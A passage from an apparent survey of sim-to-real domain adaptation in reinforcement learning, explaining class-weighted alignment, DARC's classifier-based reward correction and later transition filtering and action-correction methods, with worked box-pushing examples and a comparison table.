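In an ablation on handwritten digits, Tachet des Combes and colleagues removed 70% of the source examples for half of the digits. Ordinary gradient reversal then reached 83.2% accuracy in the target domain. Using the true class weights only in the classifier's loss raised this to 84.5%, while using them only in the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%. Without the weights, the penalty had been forcing unequal mixtures of digits to match. Estimated weights in both losses improved on ordinary gradient reversal by 9.3 percentage points. These scores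 are each run's best target accuracy during training, which favours the unweighted method because its accuracy later declined.

Weights do not prevent every mismatch. If left-leaning and right-leaning poles are equally common in both domains, every weight is 1, and the discriminator still cannot detect an encoder that swaps them in one domain.

BEACON, by Zhang and colleagues, uses only weights on short windows of simulated demonstrations. For each window, it measures the average distance from the window's features to those of the nearest target windows, then divides this by the typical distance between target windows. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights, giving less weight to windows that are far from the target data or that the policy imitates poorly.

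This brought the domains' features closer together without a loss designed to do so. However, weighting only changes how much each demonstration counts, so it can't produce a strong enough push if every simulated one is too weak for the real table.

### Using a domain classifier to change the reward

A classifier that recognises the domain can also tell an agent which experiences to distrust. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC). The agent practises in the source domain, where DARC adds a correction to its reward:

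Δr = log p_T(s′ | s, a) − log p_S(s′ | s, a)

The two terms are the log-probabilities of the next state in the target and source domains. Suppose a shortcut is open on 90% of attempts in simulation and 10% in reality. Each time the agent gets through in simulation, it loses log 9, or about 2.2 points. A longer route that works equally well in both domains incurs no penalty, so the agent learns to take it unless the shortcut's advantage outweighs the penalty.

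DARC calculates the correction Δr without modeling the physics. It trains one classifier to identify the domain from a state and an action, and another to identify it from the state, action and next state. Δr is the second classifier's log-odds for the target domain minus the first's.

Suppose the agent tries the shortcut four times as often in the source data as in the target data. The first classifier gives log-odds of −1.39. The second, whose input also includes the outcome, gives −3.58 when the agent gets through. Subtracting the first from the second gives the required −2.20. The second classifier alone would reduce the reward by 1.39 even for a transition equally likely in both domains, only because the agent tried that action more often in the source. SCAL separates state frequencies from feature differences in much the same way.

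On average, the correction equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an action's outcomes in the source and target domains. The agent therefore learns to avoid actions that reveal the source domain. A confusion penalty instead changes the agent's features and leaves those actions available.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one for the target, assuming that the best target policy also does well in the source and that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source.

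The DARC experiments used three simulated robots with a joint that was disabled only in the target domain, and a running task with an obstacle that existed only there. In three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat reinforcement learning in the target domain with a fifth to a tenth of the target experience. Fine-tuning a source policy in the target did as well as DARC in two tasks. DARC worked best when the source domain offered several ways to complete a task and only some of them failed in the target.

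The box on the table is an example with no such alternative. Suppose a push of strength f moves the box 10f cm in simulation and 6f cm in reality, with random variation of 1 cm in each. The average correction is then −8f². Moving the real box 10 cm takes a push of strength 1.67, for which the average correction is −22, compared with −8 for a push of strength 1. The correction therefore favours weaker pushes, although the real box needs a stronger one. The guarantee does not apply, because the best real push would move the simulated box almost 17 cm.

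DARC's correction also does not replace image alignment. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, when the state includes a camera image, their objective splits into one term for differences in appearance and another for differences in physics. They suggest combining their method with one that adapts observations, but leave this to future work.

### Filtering, clustering and correcting transitions

More recent methods still account for different physics but measure or use the difference in other ways. *DADIFF* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifiers with a diffusion model of the target's transitions. The worse this model accounts for a source transition, the larger the penalty on that transition's reward. Across 16 simulated tasks with five seeds each, this version beat DARC and other reward-correcting methods in most cases, with an average improvement of 8.7%.

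However, all the methods that changed rewards did poorly in three tasks. A second version, which left the rewards unchanged and discarded the least plausible source transitions, did much better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent learned what to avoid from low-reward transitions, and that the filtered data kept more of them.

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) applies domain classifiers to fixed datasets. Their method groups transitions by the state they lead to and trains a classifier for each group. It then keeps more source transitions from groups where the domains are hard to tell apart. This lets an agent reuse simulated data from walking on flat ground, for example, even if the simulator handles stairs badly.

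The average gain over the strongest earlier methods was 15.5% when gravity or friction changed, but the results were uneven. With one simulated runner, the method scored 71 under five times normal gravity, where the best alternative scored 40. Under twice normal gravity, it scored 28, slightly below the 31 scored by an algorithm with no correction for physics.

The box needs a different kind of correction, one that changes the recorded action. In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train a model on target data to predict which action leads from one state to another. If a simulated push of strength 1 moved the box 10 cm, an accurate model would replace the recorded strength with 1.67, making the transition a correct example for the real table.

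The method also adjusts the reward to suit the new action. It accepts a correction only if a second model of the target's physics rates the new transition as clearly more plausible than the old one. This check matters because correcting every transition helped in some environments but caused large losses in others. With little target data, the model may never have been trained on a push as strong as the one it has to predict.

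### What does each method need to know?

The methods differ most in the data they require from the target domain. A confusion penalty requires the least, which is one reason to use it.

| Method | Needed from the target domain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confusion penalty | Images | Hides differences in how often situations occur |
| Penalty with a domain label | Demonstrations | The policy must know which domain it is in |
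| State-conditional penalty | Images and their true states | Assumes the same physics |
| Weighted penalty | Images | Can still match the wrong situations |
| Weighted demonstrations | Demonstrations | Cannot supply actions missing from the data |
| Reward correction | Transitions | The best target policy must also work in the source |
| Action correction | Transitions and rewards | Needs accurate models from little data |

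The weighted penalty also needs correct labels in the source domain. *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes reward correction less demanding in another way, by training the agent entirely in the source domain with only limited demonstrations from the target.

An unseen Procgen level provides none of these data before the test, and it has no domain label. CFG-ADDA could run with the label blank, but the policy would then receive only features from which the penalty had removed domain information.

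A state-conditional penalty could still compare the training levels with one another, because the game program has access to the true state. This would suit DARL's tasks, where the same body positions occur in front of every background. In Procgen's Maze, the state includes the layout, which identifies the level by itself, so the penalty would give the encoder no gradient. Leaving the layout out of the state would restore the gradient, but the penalty would again push the encoder to hide the walls from the agent.
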